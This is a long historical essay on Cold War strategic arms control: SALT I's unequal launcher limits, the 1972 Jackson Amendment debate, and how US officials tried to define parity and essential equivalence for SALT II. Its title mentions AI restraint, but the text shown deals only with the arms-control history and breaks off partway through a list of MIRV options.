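# Parity and essential equivalence in Cold War arms control, and whether equal caps could make AI restraint acceptable

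## What did the first SALT agreement limit, and why were its numbers unequal?

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to cap their long-range nuclear weapons. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and led to a first pair of accords, SALT I, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty gave both countries the same limits on missile defences. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years at unequal levels, about 2,358 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. Americans spent much of the 1970s arguing over what should replace those numbers in a lasting treaty. Two terms recurred in the debate. Parity meant that neither side had a meaningful overall advantage, and essential equivalence was the US standard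 under which one side's advantages could offset the other's.

### The weapons

The negotiators used the term "strategic delivery vehicles" for the three kinds of weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is fired from land, in this period usually from an underground silo. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is an aircraft with the range to reach the other country. For missiles, the negotiators counted launchers, meaning silos and tubes, because satellite photographs could show silos but not the number of spare missiles in a warehouse.

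One launcher could be worth much more than another. A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) carries several warheads, each able to strike a different target. The American Minuteman III, an ICBM, carried three, and the Poseidon submarine missile carried about ten. The number and size of the warheads a missile can hold depend on its throw weight, the weight it can carry toward its target. The Soviet Union had a large lead in throw weight, partly because of the SS-9, a "heavy" missile of a class that the United States did not have in modern form. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told Nixon in 1973 that Soviet ICBMs had four times the throw weight of American ones. He estimated that if Soviet engineers matched American technology, they could fit 20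 small warheads on each SS-9 and six on each of the lighter SS-11s, about 12,000 in all. He thought they would more probably choose fewer, larger warheads, with 12 on each SS-9 and three on each SS-11, to destroy American silos.

Both governments cared most about retaliation. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker, who then has no reason to attack. Submarines suit this purpose because they are hard to find, and bombers do because they are too slow for a surprise attack. Missiles in silos are the most vulnerable because they cannot move, and MIRV, which put several warheads on one missile, made them more so. When every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each one it destroys. *SALT II*, a history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's Historical Office, explains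 that a missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several silos, which gives the side that fires first an advantage.

### From superiority to talks

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had decisively stronger strategic forces, and the Soviet Union backed down. Moscow then began a large build-up, mainly of ICBMs. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, when it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs. Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I years, at some 200 a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. By then each country could survive a first strike and still devastate the other, which, according to the OSD Historical Office, led Nixon to negotiate. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recalled in *The Detente Dilemma*, a memoir extract in Time, that the Pentagon had been wary of SALT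 but pressed for a numerical ceiling once congressional budget cuts began to open a gap with Soviet forces.

President Lyndon Johnson announced the talks in July 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia a month later delayed them by about a year. Once they began, the Soviet side wanted to limit only missile defences, which would have left its missile programme free to continue. Nixon and Kissinger refused to limit defences without also limiting offensive weapons. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, Kissinger secretly agreed with the Soviet ambassador in early 1971 to pair a treaty on defences with a freeze on some offensive weapons, without telling the secretary of state or the chief US negotiator.

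Limits on missile defences and limits on offensive weapons belonged together. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might hope to survive retaliation after striking first, so its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm those defences. In a briefing to Congress on 15 June 1972, quoted by the National Security Archive, Kissinger argued that limits on defences would weaken the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons.

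The ABM Treaty has no expiry date, and its limits were equal. Each country could defend two areas, its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, or 200 in all. Equal limits required little change because neither country had built much. The Department of State's (1972) report to Nixon listed only one American project that would have to stop, an unfinished site near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The two countries had the same rights but were using different parts of them, since the United States had not started work on a defence of Washington, nor the Soviet Union on a defence of silos. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev cut the allowance to one site each.

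### What the Interim Agreement froze

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which covered offensive weapons, set no numerical ceiling on land-based missiles. It barred each side from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 but allowed both to finish those already under construction. The numbers come from the Department of State, which reported 1,054 American launchers, with none under construction, and "about 1,618" Soviet launchers, including those under construction. The Soviet figure was therefore an American estimate.

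A protocol to the agreement limited the United States to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62. Each side could exceed a lower baseline (656 American launchers and 740 Soviet ones) only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, either ICBM launchers of types that dated from before 1964 or launchers on older submarines. The United States had 54 old Titan missiles to trade, exactly enough to go from 656 to 710.

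| Missile launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based, at signing | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| **Total at signing** | **1,710** | **about 2,358** |
| Submarine, upper limit | 710 | 950 |
| Older launchers to retire in exchange | 54 | 210 |
| Land-based, if all the retired launchers are ICBMs | 1,000 | about 1,408 |
| **Total after the exchange** | **1,710** | **about 2,358** |

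The Soviet total was larger by about 648 launchers, or 38 percent, and the exchange could not change that. Adding the submarine limits to the original ICBM numbers gives 1,764 for the United States and 2,568 for the Soviet Union, but neither country could legally reach those totals. Later accounts contain mistakes about these figures. The OSD Historical Office gives 744 where the protocol has 710, and lists 1,618 Soviet ICBMs and 950 SLBMs as though the Soviet Union could have had both at once. Kissinger used a total of 2,359 in 1973, one more than the parts add up to.

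The agreement did not limit bombers, the number of warheads or accuracy, and it expressly permitted both sides to modernize their missiles. The United States could keep deploying Minuteman III missiles in its silos and Poseidon missiles in its submarines. Throw weight had no ceiling either, though two rules restrained it indirectly. Neither side could convert a launcher for light or older missiles into one for modern heavy missiles, which held the SS-9 class to its existing number of silos. Neither side could increase the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, but a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has about 50 percent more volume. The delegations also never agreed on what a heavy missile was. The Americans put their own definition on the record, any ICBM significantly larger in volume than the largest existing light one, but the Soviet side did not accept it.

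The agreement also did not limit mobile land-based missiles. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to count. The Soviet Union replied that a freeze should not cover weapons that neither side had, according to the official narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement*. That narrative describes the whole accord as a holding action to gain time for a fuller one.

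### The case for unequal numbers

The administration's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the Moscow summit, anticipate the objection that the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority", since the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRV while the United States could not catch up in launchers. The notes reply that the agreement should be compared with having no agreement. The United States had no plans for more ICBMs, and its next submarine, which became the Trident, could not arrive before 1978 even with a crash programme. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate it could have had 80 to 85 modern boats and more than 1,000 SLBMs in five years, compared with the 62 boats and 950 SLBMs that the protocol allowed. On this view, the freeze stopped Soviet programmes without requiring the United States to give up anything it was going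 to build.

This argument is fairly strong for submarines, because it rests on a production rate that American intelligence could observe, but it is weaker for ICBMs. Even according to the notes, the Soviet Union may not have intended to exceed its present number, in which case the freeze prevented little. William Van Cleave, a critic of the agreements, told the Senate that the case for them was basically "promissory", meaning that supporters hoped the agreements would lead to better ones, whatever their defects (testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy, 2022).

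Officials also argued that the launcher count left out most of what the United States was good at. They pointed to several offsets:

- **Warheads.** MIRV would roughly double the number of warheads on the Minuteman force, from about 1,100 to 2,100, with Poseidon adding more at sea. American missiles were also more accurate.
- **Submarines and bases.** American submarines were quieter and spent more of their time within range of their targets, helped by bases abroad such as Holy Loch in Scotland and Rota in Spain.
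- **Bombers.** The notes count about 450 American B-52s against some 190 Soviet heavy bombers.

Bombers are the easiest of these to check, because they can be added to the missile count. Kissinger did this at the 1973 National Security Council meeting with somewhat different figures, 550 American bombers (110 of them in storage) and 140 Soviet ones. The totals came to about 2,260 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union, which reduced the Soviet lead from about 650 to about 240. With the 1972 bomber figures, the lead shrinks only to about 390. Bombers narrowed the gap without closing it, so the rest of the case depended on quality. Kissinger also cautioned that bomber payload was useful for retaliation, while missile throw weight could serve a first strike, so a surplus of one did not straightforwardly cancel a shortage of the other.

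The agreement left out bombers because the two sides disagreed about which weapons counted as strategic. The Soviet Union wanted to count every American weapon that could reach its territory, including nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, which negotiators called forward-based systems. It did not want to count its own medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States. The United States regarded its aircraft in Europe as part of its commitment to its allies.

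The Soviet Union justified its higher submarine limit by pointing to the submarines of America's NATO allies and to American overseas bases. On 17 May 1972 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, declared that the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. If the allies went beyond the number they already had or were building, the Soviet Union would claim the right to add more of its own. Semenov said that even the higher Soviet limit only partly made up for the American advantage in bases. Gerard Smith, the US negotiator, rejected this reasoning, and did so again on the day of signing. Yet the White House was citing the same bases to domestic audiences as a reason why fewer American submarines were enough. Both governments believed that geography affected the balance, but the United States refused to accept it as a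 basis for the limits.

The main difficulty was how long the offsets would last. Kissinger described SALT I to the Council as giving the Soviets "quantitative advantages in return for our qualitative advantage". The launcher gap was fixed for as long as the agreement ran, but the Soviet Union could erode the American technical lead through ordinary research, which the agreement allowed. In 1973 Schlesinger reported that the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV, that it would need about two and a half years from the first tests to deployment, and that it could have a large MIRV force in the early 1980s. On that estimate, the bargain was sound for five years but would be a poor one if it lasted fifteen. At a press conference on the agreements, preserved in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Nixon said the United States had to press ahead with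 the weapons that the agreement left uncontrolled, or it would be the world's second power by the end of the decade. Kieninger argues more harshly in *Diverting the Arms Race* that Nixon and Kissinger gambled on MIRV to restore American superiority and miscalculated.

Kissinger never defended the 1972 numbers as a lasting settlement. In June 1973, in CVCE's *Press Conference by Henry Kissinger* (1973), he denied that the United States had accepted numerical inferiority, arguing that it could not have closed the gap within five years anyway, and said that a permanent agreement would need different numbers. The resolution by which Congress approved the Interim Agreement on 30 September 1972 already included an amendment from Senator Henry Jackson urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

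## What did the Jackson Amendment demand, and how did it pass?

Senator Jackson, who sponsored the amendment, was a Democrat from Washington State. He supported welfare programmes at home and opposed détente, Nixon and Kissinger's attempt to relax tensions with Moscow. Atkinson argues in *Securing Peace* (2012) that Jackson believed military superiority would embolden the Soviet Union and only American strength would bring it to accept arms reductions.

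The agreements themselves were likely to be approved. In July the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by J. William Fulbright, approved both unanimously, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Changes in Pact Text*. On 3 August the full Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Nixon had sent the Interim Agreement to both houses as an executive agreement, which needed only a simple majority in each. Jackson introduced his proposal on the day of the treaty vote, and the argument over it lasted six weeks.

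### What the text asked for

In the central clause, Congress "urges and requests the President to seek a future treaty" that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet limits. The Congressional Record (1972) for 14 September contains the full text and a long debate over what these words meant.

The clause was worded as advice. Fulbright told his colleagues that their votes bound nobody and that the president would do as he pleased. The advice still mattered because the next agreement was likely to be a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The amendment had 44 sponsors, more than the 34 votes needed to defeat a treaty when all 100 senators vote. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, objected that senators who voted for the amendment would commit themselves to a policy for years, whatever the president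 did with the advice.

"Intercontinental" restricted the comparison to ICBMs, SLBMs and long-range bombers, leaving out forward-based systems in Europe and on aircraft carriers. "Levels" meant numbers, so greater accuracy or more warheads on each missile could not make up for a lower ceiling. But the United States did not have to build up to its ceiling. Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat who supported the amendment, said the country should have the right to equal numbers if it wanted them. Jackson added that each side should stay free to choose its own mix of forces, so equal totals would not require equal numbers of submarines.

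Jackson described his goal as equal limits on the model of the ABM Treaty, but the amendment's operative words ruled out "inferior" limits only for the United States. A treaty with a lower ceiling for the Soviet Union would have met those terms.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972) opens by endorsing passages from the Basic Principles, a declaration Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 29 May. In one, the two governments agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense was inconsistent with avoiding confrontation. Jackson's section, by contrast, made the success of arms agreements depend on "a vigorous research and development and modernization program". The original wording described a programme "leading to" a prudent strategic posture. Javits thought this implied that the existing posture was imprudent, and Jackson let him change the phrase to "as required by".

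The modernization clause matched what the administration was already asking for. John Pastore, a Rhode Island Democrat, recalled White House officials telling senators that without the new Trident submarine and B-1 bomber, the United States would be at a disadvantage within five years. Harold Hughes of Iowa, an opponent, pointed out that the Senate had voted money for Trident only two weeks earlier. The Congressional Record shows that Edmund Muskie of Maine had complained on 3 August that arms agreements too often sped up competition in whatever they left uncontrolled.

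### Why Jackson wanted equal numbers

Jackson argued that "you cannot freeze technology." A Baltimore Sun editorial quoted the remark, and the Congressional Record for 11 August reprinted it. Satellites could count launchers, but in 1972 the United States could not check how accurate a Soviet missile was or how many warheads it carried. Jackson also said that Soviet engineers had always matched American technology when they thought it important. A long treaty that traded extra Soviet launchers for the American lead in MIRV would therefore preserve only the Soviet advantage.

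This was a good argument against making the 1972 bargain permanent, but it did not cover overseas bases, which were an advantage of geography. Jackson argued separately that host countries could withdraw these bases. He said the United States had until recently had bases in France and Libya, and that its position in Iceland was under threat.

Jackson expected equality to come mainly from Soviet cuts. Moscow could stop building submarines at once, short of the 62 it was allowed, and dismantle some of its older ICBMs. Muskie thought that insisting on matching numbers would either wreck the negotiations or lead both sides to build up across the whole range of nuclear weapons, and he called the formula "a prescription for an accelerated arms race". The amendment allowed either cuts or a buildup, since it required equal limits but not low ones.

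Jackson was also inconsistent about what had to be equal. *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), an Arms Control Wonk post by Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, lists Jackson's statements by date. On 3 August Jackson asked what was wrong with having the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August, and again three days later, he called for equal numbers of launchers, taking throw weight into account. On 7 September he listed ICBMs, SLBMs and intercontinental bombers. In the debate on 14 September he again spoke of numbers adjusted for "size or throw-weight".

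An agreement could meet one of these standards and fail another. The first left out bombers, in which the United States was ahead. The throw-weight version required more than equal numbers. Schlesinger estimated that the Soviet ICBM force had four times the throw weight of the American one. Because the Soviet Union also had more launchers, this meant that its average missile could carry roughly two and a half times as much as an American one. With equal numbers of ICBMs, the Soviet Union would still have had that advantage in throw weight unless one side changed its missiles. Jackson did not explain in any of these statements how large an adjustment he wanted, and the amendment itself does not mention throw weight.

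### What the White House supported

In early August Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, attacked the proposal over lunch with Kissinger, who replied that the White House was neutral. Dobrynin said nobody in Moscow would believe this, because Hugh Scott, the Republican leader in the Senate, had put his name to the proposal. He asked how Americans would feel if the Soviet side attached reservations to an agreement that both leaders had signed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kissinger's account of the lunch, and its editors' notes partly support each man. The New York Times had reported that the White House apparently backed Jackson, but Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt had advised him to tell Dobrynin that the administration had not prompted Jackson's proposal and was trying to get the language changed.

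One passage did become milder. In the August version, Jackson warned that Soviet steps endangering American strategic forces would be grounds for abandoning the agreement, even if the agreement permitted those steps. The September text only repeated an existing American position that the country's supreme interests could be in jeopardy if five years passed without a fuller agreement and American forces became vulnerable as a result.

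By 11 August the administration was backing Jackson, according to the Baltimore Sun, but it did not accept his explanation of what the amendment meant. Ronald Ziegler, Nixon's press secretary, said on 9 August that the administration did not endorse Jackson's exclusion of nuclear forces in Europe, which was a matter for the negotiators. On the same day a Pentagon spokesman said that because SALT ruled out American superiority in missile numbers, "we are recommending technological superiority". Equal numbers and better technology would give the United States an overall lead, so Soviet officials had some reason to doubt that equality was the aim.

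Senators disagreed about why the White House had taken this position. Muskie thought Nixon was reassuring the right wing of his party. Pastore, who supported the amendment, thought officials knew that they had "picked up the short end of the stick" in Moscow and wanted better terms next time without admitting it. Both explanations could be true. The administration gave up little by supporting the amendment, since it could endorse the principle and leave the definition for later.

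### The rival wordings

Nobody in the debate opposed equality. Frank Church of Idaho recalled that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had also repeatedly raised it when they met in Moscow in 1971. Alan Cranston of California said the question was how to define equality.

Fulbright offered a substitute under which the talks would aim at "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency", with negotiators weighing the quality of the weapons as well as their number. He was relying on "sufficiency", a term Nixon had used, which meant having enough force to deter an attacker by threatening unacceptable damage. Fulbright argued that beyond that point the number of missiles hardly mattered.

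Fulbright's main evidence was a set of 1968 calculations by Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense. McNamara judged that the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be an effective deterrent. He estimated that weapons equivalent to 200 to 400 megatons, if they reached their targets, would kill 52 to 74 million people and destroy 72 to 76 percent of industry. Going from 400 to 1,600 megatons would increase deaths by about half, but industrial damage only from 76 to 77 percent. The United States had 41 missile submarines, and Fulbright also quoted John Stennis, chairman of the Armed Services Committee and one of Jackson's own co-sponsors, who had said that the missiles from ten Poseidon submarines could destroy nearly three-quarters of Soviet industry.

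Ervin replied that a surprise attack could destroy much of this force, as the Japanese had destroyed much of the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Fulbright had the stronger argument, because the Soviet Union did not know where the submarines were. But his argument also weakened the case against Jackson, because if several hundred extra launchers made no difference, it was hard to explain why the United States should concede them permanently. The opponents' best answer was that insisting on equal numbers could prevent an agreement, which would matter far more than the numbers.

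Jackson objected that "equality", "parity" and "sufficiency" were three different things, and that Fulbright had defined none of them. He thought the phrase "overall equality" would let negotiators justify a permanent Soviet lead in launchers by pointing to American warheads and aircraft. The Senate rejected the substitute by 48 votes to 38, so it would have passed if six senators had switched sides.

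Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former secretary of the Air Force, then moved to delete the word "intercontinental". He said he had visited a base where each plane had a particular town as its target, and that a single fighter-bomber could carry about 40 times the destructive power of the Hiroshima bomb. He argued that the Soviet Union would never sign a treaty that ignored such aircraft. He could also quote Kissinger, who had cited forward-based systems as a reason the overall balance was satisfactory. The administration had counted these aircraft when defending the 1972 agreement, but Jackson's wording would leave them out of the next one.

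Jackson replied that most American nuclear weapons abroad were mines, artillery shells and air-defence weapons. He put the number of aircraft in Europe that could survive a Soviet attack and then hit Soviet territory at "perhaps a few tens". Symington, by contrast, was describing what the aircraft could do if they struck first or escaped attack. Jackson's argument about the allies was stronger. The aircraft were in Europe chiefly for conventional defence, and he did not think the United States should bargain them away in talks without its allies. He preferred wider negotiations between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which could also cover Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers.

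The Senate kept "intercontinental" by 51 votes to 38. Symington had said he would vote for the whole amendment if the word came out, and Javits said he would too if Jackson also accepted his small change about the strategic posture. Both men objected to the list of weapons that would count.

Muskie made the last attempt to change Jackson's wording, proposing to replace the demand about limits with "an overall equality between the United States and the Soviet Union in nuclear strength". A longer version listed some of the factors to weigh, including warheads, accuracy, throw weight, geography and survivability. Jackson asked how anyone could negotiate a treaty that froze "survivability". Muskie answered that the Senate should give negotiators an objective and let them work out the terms. He admitted that after two defeats he knew he lacked the votes, and Jackson's wording survived.

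### The vote and Jackson's purpose

The Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35 on 14 September, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. Krepon gives the same result but dates it to 11 September, three days before the debate recorded in the Congressional Record.

Krepon interprets the amendment as long-range political planning. In the Arms Control Wonk post, he argues that Jackson knew he could not stop the 1972 agreements, so he looked for wording that almost nobody could oppose, hoping for an overwhelming vote. Such a vote would give the United States leverage in the next negotiations and provide a basis for criticizing their outcome, with Jackson as the judge of whether the president had met the standard.

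The vote does not fit the first part of this very well. Jackson won about 62 percent of the votes, less than the two-thirds a treaty would need, and only after defeating several attempts to change the amendment's meaning. Some senators clearly did find the language easy to support, though. Stennis co-sponsored the amendment while maintaining that a permanent treaty should also balance warheads and destructive power, which was close to what Jackson's opponents wanted.

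The idea of a yardstick is more convincing. Jackson later judged the SALT II treaty by this standard and found it badly deficient. His shifting definitions would have made it easier to find fault with almost any agreement, but that doesn't prove what he intended in 1972. He told the Senate that he was using its constitutional power of advice to tell the president what it wanted before the new talks opened. He could have sincerely wanted to do this and also expected to use the same standard against a disappointing treaty. Church suspected that some of the amendment's supporters would prefer the talks to fail, but he offered no evidence about Jackson himself.

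### After the vote

Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September. In *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (1972), he called the agreement the beginning of a process that would limit arms and, he hoped, later reduce them. Within half an hour, he was discussing the people who would continue that process with Jackson and Kissinger in the Oval Office.

The Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 789, Conversation 4* is a subject log of the meeting. It lists Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, and his Arms Control and Disarmament Agency among the topics. The three men also discussed Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who had worked on SALT. The entries under his name include "possible firing", "loyalty" and "ideology", and a note about timing in relation to the 1972 election. The men discussed Lieutenant General Edward Rowny at some length, including his military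 career, his doctorate and how his views compared with Nixon's.

Smith left the government early in 1973, and Rowny joined the SALT delegation that year as the representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the log, Jackson took part in the conversation about these men only months before the changes, so he probably had some influence, which is remarkable for a senator from the other party. But the log is a list of subjects with almost no indication of who said what, so it is not evidence that Jackson chose Rowny or even suggested him. The meeting also covered a second Jackson amendment, separate from the one on arms, about Soviet Jews who wanted to emigrate.

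Congress accepted the unequal numbers of 1972 almost unanimously, despite the argument over equality. Only two senators voted against the Interim Agreement, according to Krepon. The House of Representatives passed its own approving resolution by 330 votes to 7 on 18 August, nearly a month before the Senate adopted Jackson's language, and accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4 on 25 September, according to Voteview. The August vote suggests that the House, at least, did not need a promise of equality in the next treaty to accept a temporary imbalance in this one. Even Pastore, who thought the United States had got the worse of the bargain, was "perfectly willing to go along with it" for five years.

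## Equality of what? How did officials define parity and essential equivalence?

The Jackson Amendment asked for equal levels of intercontinental forces, but officials preparing for the next round of talks, SALT II, still had to decide how to measure them. The word "parity" didn't settle this because it had more than one meaning. The OSD Historical Office defines parity as each country being able to absorb a devastating first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. Others used the word to mean a rough match between the forces themselves. A difference of a few hundred launchers could upset parity in the second sense but not in the first. From late 1972, American negotiators used the term "essential equivalence" for forces that were equal overall without matching in every category. To apply it, officials had to weigh one category against another, but they never agreed on how to do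 so.

### Four kinds of equality

Kissinger told the National Security Council in March 1973 that everyone agreed equality was a fundamental aim of SALT II. According to minutes published by the Office of the Historian, he then asked whether this meant equality in first-strike capability, second-strike capability, numbers of launchers and warheads, or "assured destruction capability". He did not define these standards further, but two countries' forces can be equal by one and unequal by another.

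First-strike capability is the power to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. Two countries could be equal in this respect if both had the capability or if neither did. If both have it, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, so this kind of equality is desirable only when both sides' capability is low.

Second-strike capability comes closest to what deters an attacker, but it cannot be counted by satellite because it depends on how the attack goes. In September 1974 William Colby, the director of the CIA, showed President Gerald Ford two forecasts of how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet strike, one with a single warhead aimed at each silo and the other with up to three. A colleague said recent work suggested a practical limit of two warheads per silo. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that the military's war games had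 produced less pessimistic results, according to the Office of the Historian. Negotiators could hardly write a figure for surviving missiles into a treaty when American experts could not agree on one for their own silos.

Kissinger had grouped launchers and warheads together, although launchers are easier to count. The Soviet Union led in launchers and the United States in warheads, so a treaty could equalize one without reducing the imbalance in the other.

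Assured destruction is a threshold, which McNamara described in 1966 as "a highly reliable ability to inflict an unacceptable degree of damage" on any attacker, even after a surprise first strike. Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht quoted him in an article on nuclear strategy that Muskie had printed in the Congressional Record (*Counterforce Strategy*, 1974). Two countries above the threshold are equal in this sense, even if one has twice as many missiles. Colby expected both countries to stay above it and told Ford that mutual deterrence would probably hold, although his own charts showed the number of surviving Minuteman missiles falling rapidly by the 1980s.

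Kissinger did not choose among the four at the March meeting, but he ruled out serious inequality in delivery vehicles, if only because other countries would take it as a sign of American inferiority. Nixon agreed, saying that Soviet leaders would know the real facts but that allies and the public went by appearances. This case for equal numbers was mainly political. Officials who wanted the treaty to reduce the danger of a first strike had to ask for more than equal numbers.

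### Comparing two missiles

Part of the difficulty was arithmetic. Analysts who wanted a single figure for destructive power often used equivalent megatonnage. For a force of N warheads, each with an explosive yield of Y megatons, the formula is:

N × Y^(2/3)

The exponent is two-thirds because the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its yield, and the area damaged grows with the square of that distance. A warhead with eight times the yield therefore destroys only about four times the area, so several small warheads can do more damage than one large warhead with the same total yield.

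Take a simplified case. Missile A carries one 9-megaton warhead, and missile B carries ten warheads of 0.04 megatons each.

| Measure | Missile A | Missile B | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Warheads | 1 | 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Total yield, megatons | 9 | 0.4 | 22.5 to 1 |
| Equivalent megatonnage | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.7 to 1 |

Suppose one country has only missiles of type A and the other only type B. With equal launchers, the second country has ten times as many warheads and the first has nearly four times the equivalent megatonnage. With equal warheads, the first country has ten times as many launchers and 37 times the equivalent megatonnage. If their equivalent megatonnage were equal, the second country would have 37 times as many warheads. No treaty could make the two forces equal on all three measures unless at least one country changed its missiles.

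The comparison also depends on the target. Delivering McNamara's upper figure for assured destruction, the equivalent of 400 megatons, would take about 93 missiles of type A or 342 of type B, assuming they all arrived. To destroy a concrete missile silo, a warhead has to land close to it, so a common index divides equivalent megatonnage by the square of the typical miss distance. Missile B equals missile A on that index if its warheads land about half as far from their targets as A's do. Accuracy was improving in both countries, and Jackson had already pointed out that the United States could not check Soviet accuracy from outside.

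### What the negotiators were told to ask for

Nixon's first instructions to the SALT II delegation, in National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM) 197 of 18 November 1972, called for a permanent agreement "based on essential equivalence in central strategic systems" (ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers). According to the OSD Historical Office, the memorandum required equality in ICBM numbers and overall throw weight. It also included "freedom to mix", the right of each side to choose its own combination of weapons under a common ceiling. U. Alexis Johnson, who led the delegation, described the requirement at the March meeting as equal ICBM numbers and equal ICBM throw weight.

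This standard was demanding because the Soviet Union led by about four to one in ICBM throw weight. To meet it, either the Soviet Union would have to give up most of its advantage or the United States would have to build much larger missiles. An equal ceiling on ICBMs also limited the freedom to mix, mostly for the Soviet Union, which had put most of its strength into land-based missiles.

The second set of instructions, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 206* (1973), applied essential equivalence to "the aggregate number of central strategic systems". The main demand was now an equal total, which negotiators call an equal aggregate, though equal ICBM numbers and equal ICBM throw weight were still "integral elements" of the American approach.

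In March the United States had required equal throw weight, but by 3 May it was willing to trade that requirement away. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 213* (1973), Kissinger told the delegation to propose an equal ceiling of 2,350 delivery vehicles, between his counts of the American force (about 2,260) and the Soviet one (about 2,500). If the two sides could agree on adequate controls on MIRV, the United States would accept a ceiling on further increases in ICBM throw weight, which would have left the Soviet lead of four to one in place.

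In exchange, it wanted a freeze on MIRVs for land-based missiles. Both countries would have been barred from adding systems they had not flight-tested by 1 January 1973, and from having more of their existing systems than were in service or under conversion on 1 July. The United States already had several hundred Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not tested any MIRVs, so the same rule would have kept the Soviet Union at zero. Under the freedom to mix, either side could replace ICBMs with submarine missiles or bombers, but not the reverse, which suited the American plan to move more of its force to sea.

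NSDM 216 followed within days and barred new land-based launchers and the conversion of light launchers for heavy missiles. The Soviet Union could have kept up to 313 heavy missiles and the United States none. Kissinger left these terms unchanged in September. The National Security Council's *Instructions for SALT, Geneva, September 24, 1973* (1973) added that the delegation should stress the need to control developments that could give either side a first-strike capability against major parts of the other's deterrent. Officially, then, the United States wanted both equal totals and protection against a first strike, which equal totals alone would not ensure.

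### The dispute in Washington

The Joint Chiefs of Staff took essential equivalence to mean equal rights. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)*, dated 2 May 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer proposed equal totals, full freedom to mix, and a limit of 313 modern heavy missiles for each side. He wrote "Jackson" in the margin next to the heavy-missile limit. He preferred to reduce both forces to about 2,200 delivery vehicles, but he would have accepted equality at 2,500 over any agreement that gave the Soviet Union more launchers. The United States could reach 2,500 by keeping old submarines and bombers, taking B-52s out of storage and building more of the new types. Moorer thought his plan would provide equivalence in "political image" as well as military strength. A week later, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements defined the term similarly, as equal aggregates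 and equal rights to ICBMs and heavy missiles.

But the United States had no modern heavy missile and was not going to build 313. Kissinger distinguished between "real equivalence and theoretical equivalence". When he asked which of these the right to build up to the Soviet level was, Nixon answered that it was surely theoretical. Both doubted that Congress would pay. Elliot Richardson, then secretary of defense, was more hopeful because Congress was already funding the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber.

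Ford raised the same objection in October 1974, asking what use rights were if Congress would not fund them. Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, replied that the treaty would extend 11 years ahead, into a different administration and political situation, and should not bind a future government to unequal numbers. That is a reasonable defence of an unused right, since it keeps an option open, but it does not make the forces equal in the meantime. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had a variant he called "equal rights unequally exercised". As Kissinger explained it in minutes from the Office of the Historian, each side could choose either more missiles or more MIRVs, but not both. Both would follow the same rules, and each could pick the option that suited its existing force.

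The National Security Council staff put limits on MIRVs first. Kissinger's reasoning was that the danger came from the number of accurate warheads on each launcher, so cutting launchers could even make things worse once both sides had MIRVs. Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of state, had warned that there was perhaps a year and a half left before Soviet tests made a ban impossible to verify. In May 1973 Kissinger gave Nixon three options:

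- a complete freeze on MIRV deployment, which the State Department supported and the Defense Department opposed because it threatened Trident
- a ban on MIRVs for heavy missiles, with equal numbers of light ICBMs carrying them
- a halt to MIRVs on all land-based missiles, leaving the United States with the 350 it had and the Soviet Union with none

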